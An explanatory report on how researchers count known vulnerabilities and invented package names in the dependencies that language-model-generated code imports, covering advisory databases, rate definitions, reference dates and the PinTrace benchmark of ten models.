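# Measuring Known Vulnerabilities in the Packages That AI-Written Code Imports

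## How a program's exposure through its dependencies is counted

A software dependency is a third-party package that a program needs to run. For example, Python programmers who want to fetch a web page usually import a package called requests instead of writing the network code themselves. Most programs have many dependencies. When someone finds a security flaw in one of them, every program that uses an affected version has the flaw too. The list of affected versions is public, so both attackers and maintainers can read it.

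When language models write code, they choose packages and often exact versions. The program can pass tests of its behaviour even if one of the packages it depends on has a known vulnerability. Several groups have counted how often this happens, and their figures differ widely. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents, which are language models run in a loop with tools for editing files and installing packages, chose a version with a known vulnerability in 2.46% of the dependencies they added or updated. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found at least one such version in 36.70% to 55.70% of programming tasks, depending on the model, when models were asked to give a version beside each import. These results are compatible because the first is a share of dependencies and the second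 a share of tasks, and the two groups looked up vulnerabilities as of different dates.

A vulnerable dependency is a different problem from a flaw in the generated code itself. If generated code builds a database query by pasting in whatever the user typed, the program is open to attack even if every package it depends on is sound, and the fix is to rewrite the line. Wang and colleagues cite earlier estimates that put the rate of such weaknesses in generated snippets at 12% to 65%. When a dependency is vulnerable, the generated lines may be faultless, and the fix is to change the package's version or, sometimes, to use another package.

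An invented package name that no registry lists has no versions and no published vulnerabilities, so it cannot add to the counts described here. It is a separate risk, because an attacker can register the name and publish hostile code under it. GitHub's database similarly distinguishes vulnerabilities, which usually get into a package by accident and which users fix by updating, from malware, which users have to remove.

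### Packages, versions and the files that record them

Developers download packages from a registry, a public service such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript or Maven Central for Java. PyPI alone holds more than 600,000 packages. Maintainers publish a package as a series of releases. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary* defines a release as a snapshot of the project at one point in time, labelled with a version identifier such as 2.31.0. Vulnerabilities belong to versions, so whether a package such as requests is vulnerable can only be judged for a specific version, such as requests 2.31.0.

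A project declares the packages it needs in a manifest, which in Python is often a file called requirements.txt and in JavaScript is package.json. Each line can be strict or loose about the version:

- `requests==2.31.0` is a pin, and allows exactly one version.
- `requests>=2.31.0` is a range, and allows that version and any later one.
- `requests` alone allows anything, and the installer normally takes the latest release.

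Pinning a dependency to one version makes the program behave the same way on every machine, but it also keeps out every later security fix until somebody changes the pinned version. Allowing a range of versions lets fixes in automatically, along with any change that breaks the program.

The packages in the manifest are the direct dependencies. The installer also fetches the packages they depend on, which are called transitive dependencies. A program that declares only Flask, a Python web framework, also receives Werkzeug, Jinja2 and several others. Transitive dependencies usually outnumber direct ones, and Wang and colleagues describe the full set for a typical application as dozens to hundreds of packages. A count based on import lines or on the manifest misses nearly all the transitive dependencies.

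Finding all of a program's dependencies requires a lockfile, which records the exact version of everything the installer fetched. npm's *package-lock.json* documentation describes the file as a record of the exact tree of installed packages, which lets later installs produce an identical tree. Most package managers choose one version of each package per program, but *why npm dependency trees are so big* (2026) explains that npm installs separate copies when two packages require different versions of the same dependency. A JavaScript project can therefore contain both a safe and a vulnerable copy of the same package.

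Without a lockfile, the package versions installed from a manifest depend on the date of installation. In preliminary results in *ReSolVer*, Lindquist reinstalled 100 npm projects that had published both files, using only the manifest. The new lockfile differed from the published one for 97 projects, and the other three installations ended in an error.

Old versions stay in use long after a fix exists. In *The Surprise of Multiple Dependency Graphs*, Anugerah and Martin-Jones describe the case of Log4j, a Java logging package in which researchers found a severe flaw, Log4Shell, in 2021. Three years later, 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions. Across open source, 94.9% of vulnerable downloads were old versions of packages that had a patched release available. People therefore had this problem before language models wrote code, and a rate for AI-written code means little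 without some idea of the human rate.

### What an advisory contains

An advisory is the public record of a vulnerability. It typically names the package, describes the flaw, lists the affected versions and the version that fixes it, and rates the severity. Many advisories also carry a CVE identifier, such as CVE-2021-44228 (Log4Shell), which lets different databases refer to the same flaw.

The affected range matters most for counting. In the format of OSV, an open-source vulnerability database that Google runs, a range has a boundary called "introduced" and usually one called "fixed". If a package's maintainers introduced a flaw in 1.4.0 and fixed it in 1.6.2, versions 1.4.0 through 1.6.1 are vulnerable, and 1.3.9 and 1.6.2 are not. When no fixed version is known, the range can end with "last_affected" instead. OSV advises against this when a fix is known, because "fixed" leaves fewer vulnerable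 versions unflagged. If the record for this flaw gave 1.6.0 as the last affected version, 1.6.1 would go unflagged even though it is vulnerable.

The severity rating comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws out of ten and sorts them into Low, Medium, High (from 7.0) and Critical (from 9.0). The score describes the flaw in general, and none of the rates below depend on whether a particular program ever calls the faulty function.

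Three databases supply most of the advisories, and they differ mainly in how they identify software. The oldest is the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), maintained by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has more than 200,000 CVE records and covers operating systems, firmware and network equipment as well as packages. It identifies products by vendor, product name and nine other attributes. *About vulnerability data sources*, part of the documentation for Dependency-Track, an open-source tool for tracking vulnerable components, calls this scheme a poor fit for open-source packages. Tools that list a program's components mostly identify them by package addresses such as `pkg:pypi/requests@2.31.0`. Searching the NVD for these addresses returns few or no matches, even for packages that have CVE records.

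GitHub's advisory database uses package addresses, and GitHub staff review advisories for packages from a dozen ecosystems, including npm, PyPI and Maven. The database also holds unreviewed entries that GitHub copies automatically from the NVD. GitHub does not check these entries for validity or completeness and sends no alerts about them, so a study that searched the whole database would mix reviewed and unreviewed advisories.

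OSV gathers advisories from other collections into one format. OSV's *Data sources* lists collections including GitHub's database, the PyPI and Rust advisory databases, the Go vulnerability database and several Linux distributions, and offers all the records for one registry as a single download. A research group can save that file on a given day and look up every version against the same copy.

Counting findings can overstate a program's exposure when vulnerability databases overlap. Log4Shell has one identifier in the NVD and another in GitHub's database, so a tool that reads both may report two findings for one flaw. Dependency-Track reports both by design and shows that they are linked. Counting vulnerable package versions instead of findings avoids the double counting, because each version counts once however many advisories it has.

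Severity ratings have become less uniform. NIST (2026) announced in April that it would no longer add details to every CVE in the NVD, or routinely score those already scored by the organisation that submitted them. Two flaws rated High may therefore have been scored by different organisations.

### From an import line to a flagged version

Suppose a model writes a short Python script that imports `os`, `PIL` and `sklearn`, with a comment beside the `PIL` import giving the version as 9.5.0. Wang and colleagues set out a procedure for cases like this, and other studies follow most of its steps.

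First, a program extracts the third-party packages from the generated text, along with any versions the model specified. Here it excludes `os`, because it ships with Python, and keeps `PIL` and `sklearn`, one with a version and one without.

Next, each import name must be translated into a package name, because the two can differ. On PyPI, the package that provides `PIL` is pillow, and the one that provides `sklearn` is scikit-learn. Pillow began as a copy of an older library, PIL, and kept its import name so that existing programs would still work. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* warns that installing whatever package shares a name with an import may bring in the wrong software, possibly malicious. Wang and colleagues used a translation table from the open-source tool pipreqs, which covers 1,157 packages whose names differ. A name missing from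 the table is left unchanged and may then match no package or the wrong one.

The third step determines each package's version. For pillow it is 9.5.0, which the model gave. The model gave no version for scikit-learn, so the researchers needed a rule, and they chose to assign the latest release as of February 2026.

Wang and colleagues then looked up each version on PyPI, because models sometimes produce plausible version numbers that no maintainer ever released. They set aside versions that were missing from the release history or that the maintainers had withdrawn, along with packages that PyPI did not have at all. They excluded these from the library-level calculation instead of counting them as safe.

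The researchers look up each surviving version in an advisory index they had already built from OSV's Python records. To build it, they listed every actual release that falls inside each affected range and merged records that describe the same CVE. Looking up pillow 9.5.0, for example, returns every CVE whose range includes that release. A version counts as vulnerable if it matches at least one CVE.

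What remains is to add up the results, and here studies start to diverge.

### Library rate, task exposure and severity

Let $L$ be all the library uses in the generated code. A use is one appearance of a package, so if fifty scripts import requests, that makes fifty uses. Let $L_V$ be the uses whose version resolves to a real release, and $L_U$ the uses among those that resolve to a vulnerable version. The library vulnerability rate is

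$$\text{library vulnerability rate} = \frac{|L_U|}{|L_V|}$$

where the bars mean "the number of". Because repeats count, a vulnerable version of a popular package weighs heavily in this figure, and an obscure package hardly registers.

Task exposure takes the whole task as its unit. If $T$ is the set of tasks and $L_U(t)$ the vulnerable uses in task $t$, then

$$\text{task exposure} = \frac{|\{t \in T : L_U(t) \neq \emptyset\}|}{|T|}$$

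which is the share of tasks with at least one vulnerable version. A task with four vulnerable versions counts the same as a task with one. A task in which no version resolved stays in the denominator and counts as unexposed, which is generous to a model that makes up version numbers.

The high-severity share describes the vulnerable versions only:

$$\text{high-severity share} = \frac{\text{vulnerable uses rated High or Critical}}{|L_U|}$$

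Wang and colleagues' totals include repeats, although they write this denominator as a union of sets, which would count each version once however many tasks contained it. One model alone has 1,396 vulnerable entries, more than the 1,289 distinct vulnerable versions across all ten models. A high share can therefore come from a few vulnerable versions that a model uses repeatedly.

An invented example with four tasks and ten library uses shows how the measures relate.

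| Task | Library uses | Uses that resolve | Vulnerable uses | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 2 | High, Medium |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | – |
| C | 4 | 3 | 1 | Critical |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 3 | |

In task C, the model specified a version that never existed for one package, so nine uses resolve. Three of the nine are vulnerable, so the library vulnerability rate is 3/9, or 33%. Two of the four tasks contain a vulnerable version, so task exposure is 50%. Two of the three vulnerable uses are rated High or Critical, so the high-severity share is 67%.

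If the vulnerable use in task C were in task A instead, the library rate would still be 33%, but task exposure would fall to 25%, because all the vulnerable uses would be in one task. If A, B and C each had one vulnerable use, exposure would rise to 75%. The library rate is the same in all three cases, so converting one measure into the other requires knowing how the vulnerable versions are spread across tasks.

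### Why exposure grows with the number of packages

Task exposure also depends on how many packages a task needs. If each package has a probability $p$ of resolving to a vulnerable version, and the packages are independent of one another, then a program with $k$ packages avoids all vulnerable versions with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.2$, a program with one package has a 20% chance of exposure. With three packages the chance is 49%, and with six it is 74%. The chance rises only because the model chose more packages, since each package is equally likely to be vulnerable.

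The effect is strong enough to swamp differences in $p$. At $p = 0.02$, a rate that sounds negligible, a program with 100 packages has an 87% chance of containing at least one vulnerable version. A study that reads whole lockfiles will therefore tend to report much higher exposure than a study of short scripts, even where the individual versions are better. (This is also a reason for caution about ranking models by task exposure alone, since one model may import more packages than another for the same job.)

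Independence is only an approximation, and actual exposure can be higher or lower than it predicts. Vulnerable versions often cluster, because a model that picks an old release of one package in a task is likely to pick old releases of others, and packages from the same period may go out of date together. Clustering lowers exposure for a given $p$. In the extreme case, where a program's packages are either all vulnerable or all safe, exposure stays at 20% however many packages there are. The invented example shows mild clustering. Its library rate of one third, applied to tasks with three, two, three and one resolved uses, predicts an average exposure of 57%, but the actual figure is 50% because two of the vulnerable uses were in task A.

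Packages also differ in their risk, which can make exposure higher than the formula gives. Suppose every program uses the same three packages, one with a 60% chance of being vulnerable and two with none. The average risk is still 20%, but exposure is 60%, compared with the formula's 49%. This is a realistic concern because some packages have long histories of advisories and others have none. The formula helps explain why large programs look worse, but it is a poor substitute for counting the exposed tasks.

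### The reference date

An unchanged package version can have no known vulnerabilities when it is chosen but count as vulnerable later, because a researcher finds a flaw and publishes it. Every study must therefore set a reference date for looking up versions and advisories.

Suppose a model pins a package version in March 2024, and an advisory covering that version appears in September 2025. The choice counts as safe if the reference date is March 2024, but as vulnerable if it is February 2026. Singla and colleagues examined pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code repository, and counted only vulnerabilities disclosed before each request was submitted. Wang and colleagues instead used February 2026 as the reference date for every model and task.

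The choice of a package should be judged by the vulnerabilities reported when the code was written, since an author can't knowingly avoid a flaw that nobody has reported. Someone about to install the code needs the count as of today, because they are exposed to a vulnerability whether or not the author could have known about it. For code written by a language model, the model's knowledge cutoff also matters, because its training data contains little or nothing from after that date, whereas an advisory published earlier was at least available to learn from.

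Counting vulnerabilities as of a single late date also affects comparisons between models of different ages. The ten models in the study by Wang and colleagues have training cutoffs from April 2024 to January 2026. The package versions in an older model's training data have had longer to collect advisories, so if that model has a higher rate, some of it is due to the extra time.

The choice of date matters more as disclosures speed up. NIST reports that CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same months a year earlier. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's disclosures had passed 100,000 by mid-November. These totals cover all software, not just packages, but given the upward trend, a count of old pinned versions will probably flag more of them if it is repeated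 a year later.

Using the date of writing requires accurate publication dates. Gooding (2026), in *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*, reports that MITRE, the US nonprofit that operates the CVE programme, has admitted errors on that scale. A study that took its dates from such records could misjudge whether an advisory was published before or after a pull request. A lookup as of today is much less sensitive to these errors because it depends only on whether the advisory exists.

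### Dependencies with no stated version

Models often name a package without giving a version. The researcher can leave such dependencies out, assign them the latest release, or install the program and record which versions are installed. This choice can change the result completely.

Suppose a model writes a script that imports ten packages. It pins two of them to vulnerable versions and gives no version for the other eight, whose latest releases have no known vulnerabilities. If the study counts only the pinned packages, the library vulnerability rate is 2/2, or 100%, which describes the versions the model specified. If it assigns the latest release to the other eight, the rate is 2/10, or 20%, which is closer to what a user would get by installing the packages while those releases are current.

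When code didn't state a package's version, Wang and colleagues assigned the latest release. Under that rule, the vulnerability rate for a model that seldom states versions depends mostly on the state of PyPI in February 2026 and little on the model itself. Comparing that model with one that pins every version therefore partly measures how often each states versions. The latest release can also have known vulnerabilities, because an advisory can appear before the maintainers release a fix.

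Installing the program gives the most accurate answer for one machine on one day. It accounts for cases where another package's requirements force an older version, and it reveals transitive dependencies. But it makes the study harder to repeat, as Lindquist's 97 mismatched lockfiles suggest. Researchers must also choose which version to look up when a program specifies a range. For example, `>=1.3` allows version 1.3 and everything after it, and looking up 1.3 usually turns up more advisories than looking up the version an installer would fetch.

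A later reference date tends to raise the vulnerability rate for models that pin versions, and has much less effect on models that leave the version out. A pinned version doesn't change while advisories accumulate against it, so it can look much worse at a later date. A bare package name picks up new releases, with their fixes, each time somebody installs the program afresh.

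## Which packages models import, and which names cannot be checked

A model writing a program chooses whether to use a third-party package, and which one, before any question of version arises. Many tasks need no package because Python's standard library can already parse dates, fetch web pages and read CSV files. Each package the model adds is one more version to look up. If the package name isn't in the registry, there is no version or advisory to look up.

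### Models favour old, popular packages

Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, studied both choices. They gave 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to each of six models: GPT-4 Turbo and o1-preview from OpenAI, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B and WizardLM-2. Each prompt contained only the question's title and body. They then extracted the top-level name from every import line in the answers.

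The models' code imported 87 distinct names. Of these, 47 (54%) were third-party packages on PyPI, 36 (41%) were standard-library modules, and 4 (5%) matched neither. The third-party share varied little between models, from 52% to 59%. These percentages count each name once, however many answers it appears in. The third-party share of import lines could be well above 54% if the models import a few third-party packages constantly, or well below it if they mostly import standard-library modules such as `os` and `re`.

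The third-party packages were mostly old and widely used. The median package was 95 months old, with 6,962 GitHub stars (roughly, user bookmarks) and 1,140 other projects depending on it. It had one dependency and 0.64 releases a month. Of 181 licence records, 164 were for permissive licences, which let companies use the code in closed products. Latendresse and colleagues repeated the exercise with 71 newer questions, which the models were less likely to have seen in training, and found no significant difference in any of these properties. However, with a few dozen packages in each group, the test could detect only large differences.

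None of this measures security, and the study did not look up advisories. Regular upkeep comes closest, because it suggests that maintainers will fix a flaw once somebody reports it, but the fix only helps a program whose declared version allows it. Age can also work against security, because an older package gives a model more past releases to pin. At 0.64 releases a month, a package that is 95 months old has about 60 releases to choose from.

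Models also seem to return to the same few packages. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models from 2023 and 2024 a set of 525 Python tasks that named no library, and told them to use an external one. Each model used only 32 to 39 distinct libraries. Twist and colleagues read this as a lack of diversity, but the reference solutions to the same tasks use only 34, so the narrow range may come more from the tasks than from the models. Their better evidence is that NumPy, a package for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution does not use it.

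Unneeded imports of a safe NumPy version lower a model's library vulnerability rate, while unneeded imports of a vulnerable one can expose more tasks.

### Real packages under other names

The models did not invent any of the four names that Latendresse and colleagues could not match: `cv2`, `dateutil`, `yaml` and `client`. The first three are the import names of real packages, which users install as opencv-python, python-dateutil and PyYAML. The fourth is a module inside a package called emailage. The import lines were correct, so the 5% reflects failed lookups rather than gaps in the models' knowledge of Python. The models could have been more helpful by including install commands, which appeared in only 5 of 24 answers with one of the first three names.

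Matching a name to the wrong package is harder to notice than finding no match. The study counted `sklearn` as a third-party package without a declared licence, because PyPI has a deprecated page under that name. In code, `sklearn` is the import name for scikit-learn, which has a BSD licence. An advisory search for `sklearn` would also miss the advisories for scikit-learn. Similarly, the models used `myapp` as a placeholder for the user's own code, but PyPI lists a test package with that name. Neither error adds to the count of unmatched names, so a low count does not prove that the matches are correct.

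A table that maps import names to package names fixes most of these cases, but no table can fix them all. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) point out in *We Have a Package for You!* that registries do not reserve module names, so two packages can provide modules with the same name. An import line with that name could then refer to either package.

Confusion between import paths and package names can also produce an invented package. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model turns the valid import path `google.protobuf` into an instruction to install google-protobuf. PyPI does not list that name, and the real package is called protobuf. The import line would work with protobuf installed, but the install command would fail.

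Standard-library modules cause a further error because they are not listed in any registry. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked eight small open models to list useful packages for a task. Counting names such as `os` and `json` as invented because they are missing from PyPI raised the measured hallucination rate for Python by up to 7.6 percentage points under the models' default settings, and by up to 9.4 points overall.

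An advisory search for `yaml`, `os` or an invented package returns nothing, as does a search for a real package with no recorded advisories. A program that treats an empty result as "no known vulnerabilities" will record all of these names as safe.

### How often models invented names in 2024

Spracklen and colleagues made the first large count of invented package names. They had 16 models write 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples. About half the prompts were Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

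Since import lines do not identify packages reliably, the researchers collected names in other ways. They read the install commands, which appeared in 7% of the output. They also showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code needed, and separately asked which packages would help with the original task. They compared the answers with lists of every package on PyPI and npm as of 10 January 2024.

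The models named 2.23 million packages, counting repeats, and 440,445 of them (19.7%) were on neither list. The average share was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. Without repeats, there were 205,474 invented names.

Models repeated many of the invented names. Spracklen and colleagues picked 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Repeated names are the useful ones for an attacker, who has to register a package before a developer tries to install it. Only 13% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one, and another 9% were real npm packages that the models had offered to Python users. Of all the distinct invented names, 81% were each produced by only one model.

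### The same prompts on newer models

These rates are for models from 2023 and early 2024. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. He published the results in May and issued a heavily corrected version in November. The table uses the corrected figures.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented name | Answers with no usable code |
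|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks last on one measure and first on the other. It gave no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts, and those answers stay in the denominator of the second column.

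All five models have rates between 3.59%, the best result of 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo), and 5.2%, that year's average for commercial models. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the group, is no longer an outlier, though smaller open models may still do much worse. Every model now has a higher rate for Python than for JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 pattern.

The comparison over time is a little inexact because Churilov took names from install commands and import lines, whereas most of the 2024 names came from asking the models to list packages. This difference probably matters little for the commercial models, since GPT-4 Turbo's 2024 rate for Python was 3.77% in install commands alone and 3.59% overall. For CodeLlama 7B, an open model, the figures were 16% and 26%, so some of the apparent improvement among open models may come from the change of method. The prompts have also been public since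 January 2025, and if the newer models trained on them, their measured rates are too low.

The earlier versions checked names against package lists from 2025 and wrongly counted the import names of real packages as invented. For the November version, Churilov queried each live registry using two methods, then repeated the queries at least 12 hours later. He counted a name as invented only if no package of that name existed when the model wrote it. When the two methods disagreed or the date was unclear, he classed the name as "unknown".

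Every model's rate fell by about a fifth. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 1,394 invented mentions to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were correct import names, 51 belonged to packages that already existed, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name. Eleven were reclassified as "unknown", and one was a variant spelling of a real package. Some errors of this kind probably remain, because Churilov used the same pipreqs translation table as Wang and colleagues, and it leaves out rarer names.

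The number of names that all five models invent also fell, to 104 (88 for PyPI and 16 for npm). The number first reported was 127, but the stored data gave 139. Correct import names again explain most of the removals, 26 in all. Just over half of the 104 are one character away from a registered package. Shared names are the most useful to an attacker, since one registration could reach users of several companies' models. However, four of the npm names have a prefix that belongs to an organisation, so no outsider can register them.

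Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered as real packages within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that time, but those names were registered no more often than the rest. The groups were so small that only a large effect would have been detectable. Churilov also found that the models still suggest at least 23 names under which the registries had previously removed malware.

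PackMonitor, a tool built by Liu and colleagues, stops models from inventing package names in install commands. It detects when a model is writing an install command and blocks any continuation that cannot lead to a name on the registry's list. This cut the rate of invented names to zero for all five models they tested. PackMonitor guarantees only that the package exists, so the installed version may still be vulnerable.

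### Components outside the manifest

Models can bring in outside code besides the packages in a manifest. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, built a tool called SSCGuard to check several kinds of this code. They turned Stack Overflow questions into 439,138 prompts, covering five programming languages and build configuration, and gave them to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 3.1.

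Li and Gao report far higher rates of invented package names than Churilov, averaging 33% to 53% depending on the model. Much of the gap comes from the prompts. Li and Gao put each coding question in four forms, including one that asked directly for one package and another that asked for five. For Python, GPT-4o-mini's rate was 8.36% on the plain question and 37.09% when the prompt asked for a package. PHP also raises the average, because its package names need a prefix that identifies the publisher, and the models often left it off. Some of the PHP names counted as invented may therefore refer to real packages.

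SSCGuard also looked for vulnerable versions of JavaScript libraries that web pages load straight from a web address. A study of manifests would miss these because they don't need an entry in package.json. The address often includes the version number, which Li and Gao compared with the vulnerability list of retire.js, an open-source scanner. Across the four models, 4.58% to 6.97% of these versions were vulnerable. One example was version 0.21.1 of axios, a library for making web requests, which has a high-severity flaw. The retire.js list covers only 64 popular libraries, so flaws in any others went uncounted.

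Another 2.59% to 4.69% of packages were deprecated, meaning their maintainers had marked them as abandoned. A deprecated package with no known vulnerability would pass an advisory check, but if someone later finds a flaw, there may be nobody to fix it.

Nonexistent names were more common in build files. Li and Gao used 20,010 prompts that asked for a configuration file for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests a project automatically. Such a file lists plugins and their versions, as in `actions/checkout@v4.0.1`. The service downloads and runs these plugins during the build, so they are effectively dependencies. Between 70% (GPT-4o-mini) and 96% (one of the Llama models) of the plugins did not exist. These are probably percentages of distinct plugins, since most configuration files use a few standard ones, such as `actions/checkout`, that do exist.

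Invented versions were rarer, at 2% to 9%. In one case, GPT-4o-mini specified version 23 of a deployment plugin that had only reached version 3. SSCGuard checked whether plugin versions existed but did not search for advisories, so the study gives no vulnerability rate for plugins.

Between 0.10% and 2.18% of the build files had a code injection flaw. In a typical case, the file pastes the title of a pull request into a shell command, so anyone who can open a pull request can run commands on the build machine. The flaw is in the generated text itself, so it does not belong in a count of vulnerable dependencies.

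### What to do with unmatched names

How a study treats unmatched names can matter more than the differences between models. Suppose two models each name 1,000 third-party packages, and 20% of the packages that resolve are at vulnerable versions. Model A has 40 unmatched names and model B has 400.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Packages named | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unmatched | 40 | 400 |
| Resolved | 960 | 600 |
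| Vulnerable | 192 | 120 |
| Rate among resolved packages | 20% | 20% |
| Rate if unmatched names count as safe | 19.2% | 12% |

If the unmatched names stay in the denominator, model B looks much safer, but only because so many of its names have no match. The study should therefore exclude unmatched names from the denominator, as Wang and colleagues did, and report their number beside the rate. Readers can then see that model B's 20% is based on only 600 of its 1,000 packages.

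Researchers should exclude a name only after trying to match it to a package. PyYAML and opencv-python are real packages that code imports as `yaml` and `cv2`, so a count that drops those names misses any vulnerable versions the models chose. The filtering and translation that Wang and colleagues used therefore have to happen before any names are excluded, and the filter should also catch imports of the user's own files. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a coding agent with a similar step, which matches import names to package names before it rejects an answer.

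If some unmatched names might be real packages, the researcher can give a range for the model's rate, counting all of those names as safe for the low end and as vulnerable for the high end. Model A's range is 19.2% to 23.2%. Model B's is 12% to 52%, which is too wide to support any ranking. Names that are definitely invented do not belong in this calculation, because they have no versions.

Unmatched names also lower measured task exposure, because a task counts as unexposed when none of its imported names can be matched to a package. Reporting the share of tasks with at least one unmatched name shows how much of a low exposure figure could come from this.

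The report should also give the date of the registry check. An invented name can later become a real package, as 25 of Churilov's did, and a lookup after that would match it and probably find no advisories. Names that once hosted malware need their own category. On npm, 13 of them now lead to the registry's harmless placeholder, so they would pass a check that tests only whether the package exists.

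## PinTrace: the versions ten models chose for 1,000 Python tasks

A model can name a real package but choose a version with known vulnerabilities. To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues built PinTrace, a set of 1,000 programming tasks, and gave it to ten models released between April 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are closed commercial models, and the other seven have public weights.

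### The tasks and the two prompts

The tasks are Stack Overflow questions from 2020 to 2025. Each has an accepted answer with valid Python code that imports a third-party library. Three quarters date from 2020 to 2022 and only 40 from 2025, when far fewer people were asking questions on the site.

Wang and colleagues considered only libraries with at least one vulnerability in OSV's Python records, so that every task could in principle produce a finding. This left 405,707 questions. Popular libraries would have dominated a random sample, so the researchers set roughly equal targets for the number of questions per library and met them as closely as they could. The final 1,000 tasks cover 267 libraries. The data-analysis package pandas appears in 142 tasks, NumPy in 123, the web frameworks Django and Flask in 88 and 61, and requests in 56. No other library appears in more than 26.

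PinTrace's rates do not describe Python code in general because of the eligibility rule. If half the library uses in ordinary code were of packages that have never had an advisory, a library vulnerability rate of 40% among eligible packages would be 20% overall. The actual reduction is unknown and may be smaller, since popular packages such as pandas and requests are eligible. Balanced sampling also gives rare libraries more weight than they have in everyday use, which could raise or lower the rates.

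Each model answered every question twice, with a different prompt each time. The "inline" prompt asked for a comment beside each import giving its version, as in `import requests  # version==2.31.0`. The "explicit" prompt asked for a requirements.txt file along with the code, and allowed version ranges as well as pins.

Python and its installers ignore comments, so a version in a comment has an effect only if someone reads it and installs that version. The inline results therefore measure the quality of the models' advice. But when someone runs an installer on a requirements file, it installs the versions listed there.

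### How many tasks were exposed

The lookups use OSV and PyPI data from February 2026, with the latest release standing in for any version that an answer left out.

| Model | Inline: versions stated | Inline: library rate | Inline: task exposure | Explicit: versions stated | Explicit: library rate | Explicit: task exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.18% | 40.51% | 46.2% | 6.45% | 21.96% | 28.1% |
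| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.43% | 38.58% | 50.5% | 15.45% | 23.91% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.26% | 42.13% | 50.7% | 8.48% | 24.58% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.26% | 40.76% | 54.0% | 51.34% | 16.30% | 23.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.89% | 45.78% | 55.7% | 45.91% | 26.78% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 94.16% | 40.35% | 50.4% | 40.49% | 26.56% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 62.29% | 37.60% | 51.7% | 43.49% | 26.90% | 36.9% |
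| Qwen3 30B | 26.83% | 32.85% | 36.7% | 59.19% | 32.37% | 44.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 91.15% | 45.42% | 52.1% | 19.26% | 22.11% | 30.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.92% | 38.59% | 51.7% | 7.69% | 17.16% | 21.8% |

The headline range of 36.7% to 55.7% is the exposure under the inline prompt. The prompt mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of library uses in comments but only 6% in requirements files, although the requirements-file prompt also asked for versions. Most models followed the same pattern, but Qwen3 30B gave versions more often in requirements files.

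The inline figures don't support much of a ranking. Each model answered each question once per prompt, and with 1,000 tasks the sampling error is about three percentage points either way. Six models fall between 50.4% and 52.1%, a range smaller than that error. Kimi K2.5 has the worst result, but it also imported the most, with 3,532 library uses against Gemini's 2,255.

### The same old versions

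The models mostly chose the same versions. For requests, which has had more than 50 releases, 75% of the versions they stated were 2.31.0. For djangorestframework, an extension of Django, 73% were 3.14.0, and for NumPy, 43% were 1.24.3. The models also chose the same vulnerable versions, with each of the five most common appearing in the results of at least nine models.

These versions are also old. Wang and colleagues found that the median release date of the versions each model stated was between 9 months (Kimi K2.5) and 31 months (Qwen3.5) before that model's knowledge cutoff. They suggest that models learn to favour versions that have been out for years because these appear in far more documentation and requirements files than recent ones. They did not examine training data, but the agreement between models from different companies fits this explanation.

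According to Requests' *Releases*, requests 2.31.0 came out on 22 May 2023 as a security release, because earlier versions could leak the password for a user's proxy server. The maintainers urged affected users to move to 2.31.0 or later, and it remained the newest version for about a year. Anyone who wrote a requirements file or a security guide in that year had good reason to name it.

Then, on 20 May 2024, an advisory appeared for 2.31.0 itself. According to OSV's *GHSA-9wx4-h78v-vm56* (2024), a program that skips the certificate check on its first connection to a site may keep skipping it even after the programmer turns the check back on. Version 2.32.0 fixes this. Nine of the ten models have cutoffs later than the advisory, so they could have learned that 2.31.0 was no longer safe. But much of the text that mentions 2.31.0 presumably dates from when it was the recommended version.

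The questions may also contribute. Some from 2020 to 2022 probably contain code or error messages from old releases, which could steer a model towards versions from that period.

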